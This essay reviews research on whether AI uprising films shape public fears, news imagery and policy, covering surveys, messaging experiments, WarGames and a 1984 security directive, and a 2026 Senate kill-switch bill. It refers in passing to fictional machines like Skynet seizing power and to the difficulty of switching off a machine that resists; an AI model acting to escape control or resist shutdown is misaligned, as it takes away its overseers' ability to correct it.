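Films about AI uprisings usually show a machine with broad intelligence both killing people and ruling them. Someone who knew AI mainly from films might conclude that simpler machines can't be dangerous. Many experts assume that films mislead the public in ways like this. The scholars Chubb and colleagues interviewed thought that popular culture had polarized public opinion about AI. They were reporting an impression, not measurements, and research on audiences only partly supports it.

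### How a film could change a belief

The oldest explanation is cultivation theory, which the communication scholar George Gerbner developed in the 1970s. He thought people who watch a lot of television gradually come to believe the real world resembles the world on screen, even if no single programme convinces them. Later researchers applied the idea to particular genres. If the theory is right, someone who has seen forty films about rebellious computers should find a rebellion more plausible than someone who has seen two.

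Psychologists who study narrative transportation, the experience of getting lost in a story, expect a faster effect, because a viewer wondering whether Sarah Connor will get out of the factory alive isn't checking whether a missile computer could really become self-aware. *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) summarizes evidence that immersed viewers are more likely to adopt beliefs that fit the story and to think well of its protagonist. These effects don't necessarily make viewers afraid of AI, since the heroes of uprising films usually win, and in *Terminator 2* one of them is a machine.

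People also judge how likely an event is by how easily they can think of an example, a shortcut that psychologists call the availability heuristic. No AI has ever taken over a country, so the only example that comes to mind may be a film scene. Bostrom's good-story bias relies on much the same idea. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) use the heuristic to explain why the public responded so strongly to news of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. They suspect that films can have the opposite effect, because a takeover that looks like a blockbuster seems to belong with superhero villains rather than serious policy.

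Cultivation takes years, so researchers usually look for it by comparing people who watch a lot with people who watch little. Transportation and ease of recall could affect viewers in a single evening, so they are easier to study in an experiment. Viewers can also reject what they see, as Nader and colleagues point out, and many people enjoy *The Terminator* without believing any of it.

### What surveys of viewers find

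In the spring of 2020, Nader and colleagues surveyed 1,222 Americans, chosen to match the population in age, education and gender. They listed ten things and asked which of them AI can do. 228 people, about 19%, ticked "take over the world". Far more thought that AI could replace human jobs (624) or run surveillance on people (532), and 87 thought it could feel emotion. Yet 527 people said that killer robots came to mind when they thought of AI in entertainment. Many of them evidently did not believe that AI can take over the world.

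The researchers expected people who learn about AI from entertainment to believe in the abilities that films show. But the 560 people who named entertainment as a source were about as likely as everyone else to think that AI could take over the world. They were somewhat more likely to believe in job losses and surveillance, but so were people who named the news. Most respondents had several sources, so these groups overlap heavily, which could easily hide a small effect of films.

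Nader and colleagues reported a link between beliefs about real AI and the opinion that entertainment portrays AI realistically. The table gives percentages calculated from the counts in their paper. An odds ratio compares the odds of holding a belief in the two groups, so 1 means no difference.

| Belief | Among people who find portrayals realistic | Among people who don't | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
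| AI can take over the world | 24% (108 of 455) | 19% (33 of 175) | 1.3 |
| AI can replace human jobs | 54% (247 of 455) | 69% (120 of 175) | 0.5 |
| AI can run surveillance on people | 45% (207 of 455) | 59% (104 of 175) | 0.6 |
| I could have an affectionate relationship with an AI | 42% (153 of 361) | 15% (23 of 149) | 4.0 |
| I am optimistic about the future of AI | 83% (300 of 362) | 64% (77 of 121) | 2.8 |

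The takeover result is much weaker than the paper's p-value of .005 suggests. A simple chi-square test on the four takeover counts gives a p-value of about .19, which means that a difference at least this large would turn up nearly one time in five if the groups didn't really differ. Researchers usually want that probability to be below .05.

The printed figure may come from a test that also included people who neither agreed nor disagreed that portrayals are realistic. If everyone answered that question, this group had 592 people, of whom only 87 (15%) thought AI could take over the world. Including them makes the overall result significant, but mainly because they were less likely to believe in a takeover. The result doesn't show a clear difference between people who find films realistic and those who find them unrealistic.

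Even if the gap is real, three quarters of the people who considered portrayals realistic did not think that AI could take over the world. They were also more optimistic about AI than people who found portrayals unrealistic, so by "realistic" they probably did not mean that they expected something like Skynet. Asked about particular titles, 35% called the portrayal of AI in the *Terminator* films realistic and 49% called it unrealistic. For *I, Robot*, the figures were 51% and 29%, although the film's central computer seizes power. Some of those respondents may have been thinking of its household robots.

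Other surveys suggest that people who like science fiction also tend to like AI. The University of Delaware's *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors impacting views* (2020) describes a March 2020 survey by the university's researchers of a representative sample of 1,900 American adults. Among frequent science fiction viewers, 67% wanted more development of AI, compared with 55% of people who didn't watch any. Frequent viewers were also more likely to expect AI to benefit society. Paul Brewer, one of the researchers, found this fascinating because science fiction films so often portray AI negatively. He and his colleagues reported the same association in a 2022 journal article.

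In a 2018 study of American opinion on "killer robots", Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found that people who watched more science fiction had more reservations about developments in robotics, which is closer to the expected fear. The two results can both be right because the questions were different. A person might want better medical software and still want armies to keep armed robots off the battlefield.

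The type of story people watch may matter more than how many hours they spend watching. For *Great Expectations?* (2019), Horstmann and Krämer interviewed 13 students and surveyed 433 people online about social robots, meaning robots that interact with people. Respondents who knew more fictional robots they saw as negative were more likely to expect real robots to become a threat to humans. A survey that counts all science fiction together would not show this difference, because it treats *WALL-E* and *The Matrix* as the same exposure.

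*"Scary Robots"* (2019), a British survey by Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal, asked people about eight common stories of what AI might do. Most of the eight caused more concern than excitement, according to a summary in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* by Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021). The survey measured how people react when a researcher describes a story to them, so it doesn't show that having heard the story before made them worried.

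Kelley and colleagues surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019. Films and television shows were the third most common source of information about AI (40%), after social media (45%) and television reports (42%). Only 13% had learned about AI from using products that contained it. That share must be far higher now that more than a billion people use AI. Some respondents cited films as if they were evidence, a habit Yudkowsky complained about. One American asked whether nobody watched films or read science fiction, because "It ALWAYS ends badly". An Australian thought that AI might be "the beginning of the end (a la Terminator)".

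When Kelley and colleagues asked what feelings AI brought to mind, about 30% of Americans and 33% of Canadians gave a worried answer, compared with 11% of Nigerians and 9% of Indians. Hollywood films reach all four countries, so their plots alone probably don't explain the difference. But the survey didn't compare what people in each country had watched, and Kelley and colleagues warn that respondents in India are especially likely to give answers they think will please.

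### Why these surveys can't show what films do

All of these results are correlations, and most could plausibly be explained without films changing anyone's mind. For example, people who already like technology may choose to watch science fiction. In the University of Delaware survey, 63% of people who used a voice assistant such as Siri supported developing AI, compared with 51% of people who didn't. Science fiction fans and non-viewers differed by the same 12 percentage points. A general enthusiasm for technology could explain both gaps.

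Fans may also be enthusiastic about AI because of the films themselves. David Kirby, who studies science in film, argues that a film can demonstrate a technology that doesn't exist yet. Seeing someone use it makes it seem possible and sometimes desirable to audiences, even when things go wrong in the plot. HAL, for example, commits murder but is an excellent assistant for most of the film. The surveys fit this explanation about as well as they fit the idea that fans already liked AI.

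It's also unclear whether films make people afraid or fear shapes how people respond to films. People who already consider a takeover possible have a reason to call uprising films realistic, so Nader and colleagues may have measured the same opinion twice. Similarly, people who are nervous about robots might remember more of the frightening ones when Horstmann and Krämer ask. Researchers can adjust for age, education and politics, but it's hard to adjust for personality traits that shape both a person's taste in films and their view of machines.

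Researchers also have few non-viewers to compare with viewers. Kelley and colleagues cite a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several films about AI, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. These people are probably unusual in other ways, and they may know the plots anyway from jokes and newspaper headlines. A comparison of viewers and non-viewers might therefore show no difference even if uprising films had made an entire country slightly more afraid of AI.

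An experiment avoids most of these difficulties. If researchers pick at random who watches a film, viewers and non-viewers will start with roughly the same tastes, fears and politics, so any difference afterwards probably comes from the film. The closest published tests used news reports, lectures and headlines rather than feature films, and some had no comparison group.

### Warnings presented as fact

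The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to raise public awareness of existential risks, tested news articles and videos about AI and human extinction. Its researcher Alexia Georgiadis ran ten surveys with 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants listed and ranked the events that could cause human extinction within a century and estimated the probability that AI would do so. They then read or watched one item and answered the same questions again.

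Participants' average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Between 26% and 64% of participants, depending on the item, ranked AI higher than before or mentioned it for the first time. Videos raised estimates significantly more than articles did, as one would expect if absorption in a story matters. But Georgiadis didn't compare a video and an article with the same content, so the difference could also come from the speakers, the length or the arguments. One reader of the results thought a CNN clip featuring Stephen Hawking did especially well because of Hawking's reputation, and another credited James Barrat, who also speaks in it and is a good talker.

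The study has two larger weaknesses. Nobody in it watched an unrelated video for comparison, so some of the increase may come from answering the same question twice, a few minutes apart, with a warning in between, since most people can guess which answer the researcher wants. Georgiadis also didn't check how long the effect lasted. She cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted, but that research concerned other interventions.

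Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. A commenter on the study warned that Prolific's American users are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. This skew makes the averages a poor guide to what the American public believes. It affects the size of the change less, unless liberals respond to warnings differently from everyone else.

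A study at Harvard University in March 2026 had similar limits and a much more worried audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares what people thought before and after an event with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, drawing on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end.

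They asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people in the room, 89 answered both times. Among them, 54 gave the same answer as before, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but the mean, which Kestin and Soares calculated from the middle of each range, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%.

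People who had heard little about the subject changed their minds the most. Of 15 such attendees, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average increase of 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. This pattern is plausible, since a familiar argument is less surprising. But ten experts is a very small sample, and Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, which may have changed how much people thought they had known beforehand.

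These 89 people can't represent the public. They chose to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their starting median was about 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The researchers weren't asked to assume that development would continue unimpeded, which probably explains some of the gap. Attendees may also have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard, although their answers were anonymous. Soares was studying the effect of his own talk, so an independent repetition with a comparison group would be useful.

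Both studies make it likely that a direct warning raises people's estimates for at least a few minutes. They are much weaker evidence about films, because a lecturer tells the audience that the danger is real, while a film is presented as fiction.

### Whether talk of doom hides present harms

Critics of doomsday stories often worry less that the stories spread false beliefs than that they distract people from present harms such as biased software, fake videos and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested for this distraction in three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. They published their hypotheses and plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick convenient results afterwards.

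Hoes and Gilardi assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. Another read about immediate harms such as discrimination and misinformation, a third about benefits, and the control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. Later experiments also asked how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

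The doomsday headlines modestly raised the rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rating rose by 0.31, but this rise was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the many comparisons they made.

Concern about immediate harms did not fall consistently. In the first experiment, the doomsday headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. The best evidence that the headlines distract from immediate harms comes from the second experiment, where participants rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After adjustment, the p-value was .051, just above the usual threshold for significance. In the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants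 instead of 3,000, the change was small, statistically insignificant and in the opposite direction. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests a few striking results will appear by chance.

Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. This is probably partly because the question asked about the next ten years. Biased software and fake videos already exist, so a sensible person would rate them as more likely even if extinction worried them more. Participants rated the impact of both kinds of risk about equally, which is surprising because extinction would kill everyone.

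The distraction argument therefore looks weak for individual readers. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concludes that public debate shouldn't be "either-or". However, the experiments measured opinions straight after people read a few headlines, so they can't rule out the slow effect that cultivation theory predicts. A newspaper or ministry could also neglect present harms while the public remained worried about them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, makes this distinction and treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulation as an open question.

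### What people fear in late 2026

Hoes and Gilardi collected their data in the first half of 2024. American polls since then show widespread fear of AI, including fear of the outcomes that uprising films depict. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from 30 September, found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Politico polled 2,064 American adults in the same month, according to the Pakistani outlet Express News. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) presents the result as fear in its headline, while Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes about two-thirds of respondents as warning of a moderate risk, which is not quite the same as being afraid.

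*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and researchers at the University of Chicago. In that survey, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. The share who thought it was too quick was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a similar figure, 63%, from a February survey. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* finds that Americans would rather slow AI's development than stop it.

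About eight in ten respondents to the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, note that about as many said the same of protecting American workers. They describe AI escaping control as "once the stuff of science fiction" but now a more pressing concern. The question measures priorities rather than expectations, so respondents could consider human control very important without expecting AI to escape it.

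When polls let people compare dangers from AI, they usually rank the more immediate ones first. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll had found that seven in ten expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that a majority expect AI to put their personal information at risk.

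People are also less willing to act on the fear of extinction than on more everyday fears. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans different sets of four short messages, drawn from 18 messages on six themes, and asked which would be most and least likely to make them take action such as signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. The method measures only relative appeal, so a message that comes last may still be effective. Trippenbach and colleagues, who are campaigners looking for the best way to win support for regulation, argue that people avoid reminders of death and find it hard to care about a danger unlike anything they have experienced.

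They also wrote that there was no strong evidence of growing public concern about existential risks. Polls from 2026 have probably made that judgement out of date, at least for part of the population. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in its latest figures, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, from 45% to 44%.

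This split between liberals and conservatives is some evidence that films didn't contribute much to the recent rise. Both groups have presumably seen much the same films since 2023, and several uprising films released in those years did badly at the box office. Party politics, news coverage and public warnings from people in the industry are more likely causes. Films from decades earlier could still have contributed by giving everyone a picture of what the warnings were about, but a poll can't detect that.

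Dreksler, Law and colleagues emphasize in their review of the field, *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (2025), that poll results also depend heavily on wording. "Concerned", "fear" and "moderate risk" set different thresholds, so the difference between 63% and 73% probably means very little. Neither figure shows that fear has tripled since the 2020 survey by Nader and colleagues, where the figure was 19%, because they asked what AI *can* do. A person may think that AI can't take over the world today and still be afraid that it will.

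### Whether people think danger requires general intelligence

No published study seems to measure whether viewers or the wider public believe that AI would need general intelligence to be dangerous. Pollsters ask whether AI threatens humanity, and sometimes when machines will match people, but not whether the threat depends on machines matching people. Any claim that films have taught the public this belief is therefore a guess.

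A few findings address the subject indirectly. Horstmann and Krämer cite earlier research which found that robots in science fiction films consistently had humanlike mental abilities, and that people expected real robots to have them too. Films may well encourage viewers to imagine AI as having general intelligence. But someone who imagines AI that way can still believe that a simple machine could start a nuclear war.

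In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, a Canadian was worried about AI "getting smart enough to take over and control us", which implies that a takeover requires a certain level of intelligence. Two participants in the discussion groups that Nader and colleagues held before their survey watched clips of Skynet from *Terminator 2*, but neither concluded that the danger had to come from a machine like it. One said that a realistic disaster would involve an AI that was "very smart in one way but extremely stupid in another", and that it might destroy the world by accident while trying to improve some product. The other thought that AI would not cause a doomsday scenario but that "someone would cause a doomsday scenario with AI". The participants were university students and staff, so their views may not be typical.

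Even if people believe that an AI uprising would require general intelligence, they also seem unlikely to take much comfort from the fact that general AI hasn't arrived, because they think it probably will within a decade. Nader and colleagues cite a 2019 report by Allan Dafoe and Baobao Zhang, in which Americans gave a 54% chance that within ten years machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than a typical person. They expected those machines to do more harm than good.

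The survey responses that Nader and colleagues made public could provide a partial answer. The data would show whether the 228 people who thought AI could take over the world also credited it with many other abilities, such as solving problems, learning new things and interpreting speech. If they ticked nearly everything, they were probably picturing a general mind. If many of them ticked little else, they may have been thinking of something simpler, or just answering carelessly.

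A proper test would need an experiment. Researchers could randomly assign people to watch *I, Robot*, in which the dangerous machine has broad intelligence, the *Black Mirror* episode "Metalhead", in which the machine only hunts, or a film without machines. A week later, they could ask how dangerous it would be to connect a narrow missile-warning system to nuclear launchers. If the *I, Robot* viewers were less worried than those who saw the film without machines, this would be good evidence that uprising stories make narrow machines seem safe. If they were more worried, they would be drawing a cruder lesson from the film, that putting computers in charge of weapons is a bad idea.

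## How film images reach newsrooms, governments and armed forces

A film can matter politically without changing what most viewers believe, if it reaches the right editor, president or general. Researchers can't run experiments on such people, but officials leave memos, directives and dated speeches, which sometimes show whether a film changed a decision or only gave someone a memorable phrase.

### Robots in the picture library

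Sam Altman complained in December 2023 that when OpenAI started, "every article about us used the same Terminator photo". Reason's review of the 1984 film, *The Terminator*, quotes the remark along with his admission that the greatest science fiction stories he knew were about AIs going rogue. OpenAI's early work included programs that learned to play video games, so the photo was a strange illustration. "Every" is surely an exaggeration, and Altman had a business reason to prefer friendlier pictures. But AI Snake Oil's *Generative AI models generate AI hype* describes a similar habit. It lists the usual stock photos as humanoid robots, floating numbers on blue backgrounds and robot arms shaking human hands, and says that most of the articles they accompany are about finding patterns in data.

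Film images of AI can reach news stories even if nobody in the newsroom believes in an AI like Skynet. In the Reuters Institute's *What’s wrong with the robots?*, Maggie Mustaklem, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, explains that journalists rarely help choose the final pictures for their stories. Most newsrooms presumably use stock libraries, which offer little except blue brains, cyborgs and robots touching screens of code. She says these pictures look much as they did 10 or even 25 years ago.

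Mustaklem argues that pictures of glowing brains make readers think AGI has arrived, when most AI is narrow. That part of her criticism is dated, but pictures of robots are still misleading. A language model has no face or hands, and a company can run thousands of copies of it at once, so a picture of one thoughtful robot gives readers a poor idea of what to watch for.

Researchers who have counted the pictures in AI news disagree about how common robots are. *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, by Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues, examined 818 images from 589 articles about AI in six German newspapers and magazines, published in 2019 and in the year from November 2022. People appeared more often than robots, and the pictures mostly matched the text. The same paper reviews two earlier counts. Zhai and colleagues used a computer to analyse news images from the website AI Topics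 and found that robots were the most common type and became more common between 2015 and 2019. Kong found people in 72% of the AI pictures in the *New York Times* and 85% of those in *China Daily*, but pictures of the AI itself typically showed a humanoid robot.

The choice of sources probably explains much of the disagreement. The German titles are all national quality papers, which can send a photographer to a laboratory, while smaller outlets have to use stock images. Kong's result also suggests how a rare image can become the standard one. If a newspaper illustrates most of its AI stories with researchers and executives but uses a robot whenever it needs to show the technology, readers will learn that AI looks like a robot.

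### A mind in the headline

Headlines can suggest that a technology has a mind, even without a picture. *AnthroScore* (2024) introduces a measure of how far a text treats a technology as human, and reports that news headlines do so more than the abstracts of research papers, including the papers the news stories cite. In the most humanizing headlines, typical verbs for the technology were "beat", "hire" and "fool".

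*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that more than a fifth of the sentences it examined from before ChatGPT's release repeated one cliché, a story showing what "AI thinks" a celebrity will look like at 50, 60 or 70. These stories credited the image generators of 2022 with opinions, although the generators were very narrow software. The paper also notes that journalists now use "AI" even for simple single-purpose algorithms. Someone who reads that AI has aged a film star, beaten a champion and written an essay could easily assume that one machine did all three.

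British news coverage persistently, and perhaps deliberately, builds up the idea of a machine with general intelligence. *What to expect when you're expecting robots* analyses how outlets choose their sources and compare AI with other things, and concludes that they lead readers to expect a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", which it defines as a collection of technologies that can solve nearly any problem. This coverage doesn't present the technology as rebellious, so readers can pick up the idea of a general mind from cheerful business news and then get the idea that it might turn on them from films.

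### Counts of fear in the news

In the longest count of press coverage of AI, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout the period from 1986 to 2016. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than three million *New York Times* articles and paid people to label over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. One would expect gloomier coverage if uprising films had set its tone.

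The share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control of AI grew to more than three times its 1980s level. The researchers defined this category using Skynet and the film *Ex Machina* as examples, so film images had at least reached the researchers themselves. But they found only 231 mentions in thirty years, and they counted a paragraph if just one of its three readers applied the label. When they checked that rule on a different fear, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong. With so few cases, the increase could be partly noise.

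The timing also doesn't suggest that films were the cause. The association between AI and science fiction in the newspaper peaked in the early 1990s, well before the fear of losing control became common. AI coverage rose sharply from late 2009, after a front-page story about a meeting where computer scientists discussed whether to limit some research. Fast and Horvitz don't claim that the story caused the rise, and Horvitz was involved in the meeting. Still, scientists' public expression of worry is at least as good an explanation as a film released twenty-five years earlier.

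A newer study, *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026), covers the period around ChatGPT's release. It analyzes 8,924 articles about AI published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Piper and Pearman used two language models to summarize the moral of each article. Cautionary morals were 15.1 percentage points more common in North American articles than in the others, while morals about innovation and cooperation were less common.

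Most of that gap seems to come from North American news being gloomy in general. Piper and Pearman compared the AI stories with 4,000 others that their search had found but that weren't mainly about AI. In North America, the AI stories were negative less often than the others (33.1% compared with 40.8%). In the other regions, between 12.8% and 14.7% of AI stories were negative. Once the researchers adjusted for tone, the gap in cautionary morals shrank to 5 points.

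The adjustment may remove too much, because a warning about AI usually makes a story negative. The comparison with other news avoids this problem and is more convincing. The words that most distinguished the North American morals included "greed", "exploitation" and "bias". These are mostly complaints about people and companies, and presumably not what a newspaper would worry about if it took its view of AI from *The Terminator*. However, agreement between the two language models on keywords was only moderate, and the study stops two years before the fears of late 2026.

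### *WarGames* and the directive of 1984

The best-documented case of a film influencing government policy on computers began on Saturday, 4 June 1983, when President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David, his country retreat, the day after it opened. In the film, a teenager dials into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. MEL Magazine's oral history, *How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies*, reports that Lawrence Lasker, one of the film's writers and the son of old friends of the Reagans, arranged the screening. He phoned Nancy Reagan's office after spotting her in a motorcade in Los Angeles.

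The following Wednesday, Reagan met cabinet members, advisers and sixteen members of Congress to discuss a new nuclear missile and arms talks. *Dark Territory*, Kaplan's history of cyber war, recounts that Reagan put down his notes and described the film's plot at length while some legislators hid smiles. He then asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey passed the question to Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who dealt with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. A week later, Vessey told Reagan that the problem was "much worse than you think".

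According to Kaplan, the question led to fifteen months of memos, studies and meetings, which ended when Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 on 17 September 1984. The directive, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (White House, 1984), warns that computers and communication systems are "highly susceptible to interception, unauthorized electronic access" and similar attacks by foreign states, terrorists and criminals. It sets up a steering group of senior officials, makes the secretary of defense responsible for carrying out the policy, and puts the NSA's director in charge of the technical work.

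*National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), a file released by the CIA, contains an early draft of the directive and a covering note dated 7 September 1983. According to the note, Ken de Graffenreid of the National Security Council staff had formed a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, less than twelve weeks after Reagan's question, and worked from a draft by the NSA. The note says that adding computers significantly changed the policy's scope, and that the NSA's new role was controversial.

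The file doesn't mention the film or Reagan's question. Its dates fit Kaplan's account, and the addition of computers is what one would expect if the question had mattered. But both would also fit if the NSA already wanted to update an old directive and welcomed the president's sudden interest. The film probably sped things up, but it's difficult to say by how much.

The warning also predated the film. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had written in 1967 that anyone with the right skills could break into a computer network and roam around it. When Lasker and his co-writer Walter Parkes asked Ware whether a military computer would answer a call from outside, he told them that some officers left a connection open so they could work from home at weekends. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that Ware had warned the Defense Department for years without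 success, and that a Hollywood film proved better at getting its attention.

Kaplan writes that the directive put the NSA in charge of securing every computer network in the United States. That somewhat overstates the text, which tells the government to "encourage, advise, and, where appropriate, assist" private companies, but it describes what critics feared. Congress then passed a law, written by Democratic congressman Jack Brooks of Texas, that took the new powers away from the agency, and the subject mostly disappeared from high-level politics for about a dozen years.

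The effect of *WarGames* on Congress may be easier to demonstrate. Bankston says that committees watched clips from the film in hearings on the first federal laws against hacking, and that someone there described it as a realistic picture of the threat. Those laws, passed in 1984, led to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which is still the main federal law against hacking.

The directive and the laws addressed hackers like the film's teenage hero, not thinking machines, although the film also warns against taking people out of decisions about nuclear weapons. Lasker recalls that General James Hartinger, who ran NORAD, loved this message because the Pentagon kept pressing him to speed things up by removing humans. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who partly inspired the teenager, credits *WarGames* with putting more people back into the process. The directive doesn't order this, and Lewis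 cites no other document.

Mark Weinberg, an assistant press secretary who watched the film with Reagan, denies that films changed Reagan's policies on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union. He says Reagan had formed those views long before and watched films for entertainment. This doesn't contradict Kaplan, whose claim is only about computer security.

### Biden and the Entity

Forty years later, another president, Joe Biden, watched a film about a dangerous computer at Camp David. Boak and O'Brien (2023) report in *Biden signing new AI order* that he spent part of a weekend watching *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which an AI called the Entity sinks a submarine. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, watched it with him and said that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about". Biden issued a broad executive order on AI on 30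 October 2023, and the anecdote has become a popular explanation for it.

The film explains very little of Biden's concern about AI, as Reed's wording implies. Biden had met critics of the technology in San Francisco in June, a month before the film opened. His science advisers and his cabinet each discussed AI at two meetings, and he questioned technology executives several times. Reed also said Biden was impressed and alarmed by fake pictures of himself and his dog, and by software that can imitate a voice from three seconds of recording.

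The order's contents suggest that those demonstrations, rather than the submarine, influenced it. It asked for labels on AI-generated material, and Boak and O'Brien trace Biden's interest in this to false images and sounds and to the risk of telephone scams against older people. The order also required leading developers to share safety test results with the government. Worry about the Entity could also explain that requirement, but the administration had already obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies, so it too had a more ordinary origin. Unlike the president's staff in 1983, who had to find the answer to an unexpected question, the staff in 2023 had been working on the subject for months. Nobody has identified a sentence in the order that came from the film.

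### *The Terminator* in Congress in 2026

On 16 September 2026 John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button bill without a recorded vote, a step that needs every senator's consent. Anadolu Agency's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi* (2026) reports that the bill would make AI companies build an emergency off switch into their superintelligent models. Rand Paul, another Republican, objected, saying Congress could kill innovation if it acted before anyone understood the technology.

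News reports on the Senate's AI debate in 2026 referred to *The Terminator*. Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) described a Senate struggling with "Terminator" fears. Lower (2026), in *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled*, used the film to describe the bill's purpose and reported that Republican leaders were calling AI fearmongering a political hoax.

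Opponents of congressional action on AI can use the same films as its supporters. In *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, Charles (2026) attacked an earlier bipartisan kill-switch bill as a way for the government to shut down AI on a whim. Charles used "Skynet" to make the bill's supporters sound hysterical, and presented officials with too much power as the real danger.

None of this has produced a law. The day before Kennedy's attempt, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, listed his bill with a proposal by Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence and a safety bill by Josh Hawley, and reported that senators expected none of them to advance. Familiar films may have made Kennedy's bill easier to explain, but Rand Paul blocked it, and Touchberry (2026), in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, called the defeat the latest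 of several failures to advance AI legislation.

The bill also shows how a film can lead people to the wrong remedy. In *Terminator 2*, the attempt to switch Skynet off starts the war, even though an off switch seems the obvious answer to Skynet. An emergency button is useful only if the people in charge of it notice the problem in time and the machine can't stop them, and both conditions are harder to write into law than a requirement for the button.

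### Generals and Terminators

American defence officials have borrowed from these films for years. Reynolds (2023) collects examples in *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published with a photograph of a Terminator skeleton. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described what he called the "Terminator conundrum". He asked what happens when a machine with artificial intelligence can kill, how anyone would know what was "in [its] mind", and what America's adversaries would do with such weapons.

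Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, was more concerned with competition. He asked how the United States should respond if its rivals "go to Terminators" that make decisions faster, "even if they're bad". The autonomous weapon he described would have to be quick, but it could be rather stupid and would need only narrow skills. He named it after a much more capable film machine, which can hold a conversation and hunt a particular woman across Los Angeles.

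Other officials have used "science fiction" to describe technology that people do not yet believe is real. Lieutenant General John Shanahan told Congress that AI remains science fiction to people until they play with it, and that the military needed them to believe it was real. A government commission said in 2021 that AI would not stay in "the realm of science fiction".

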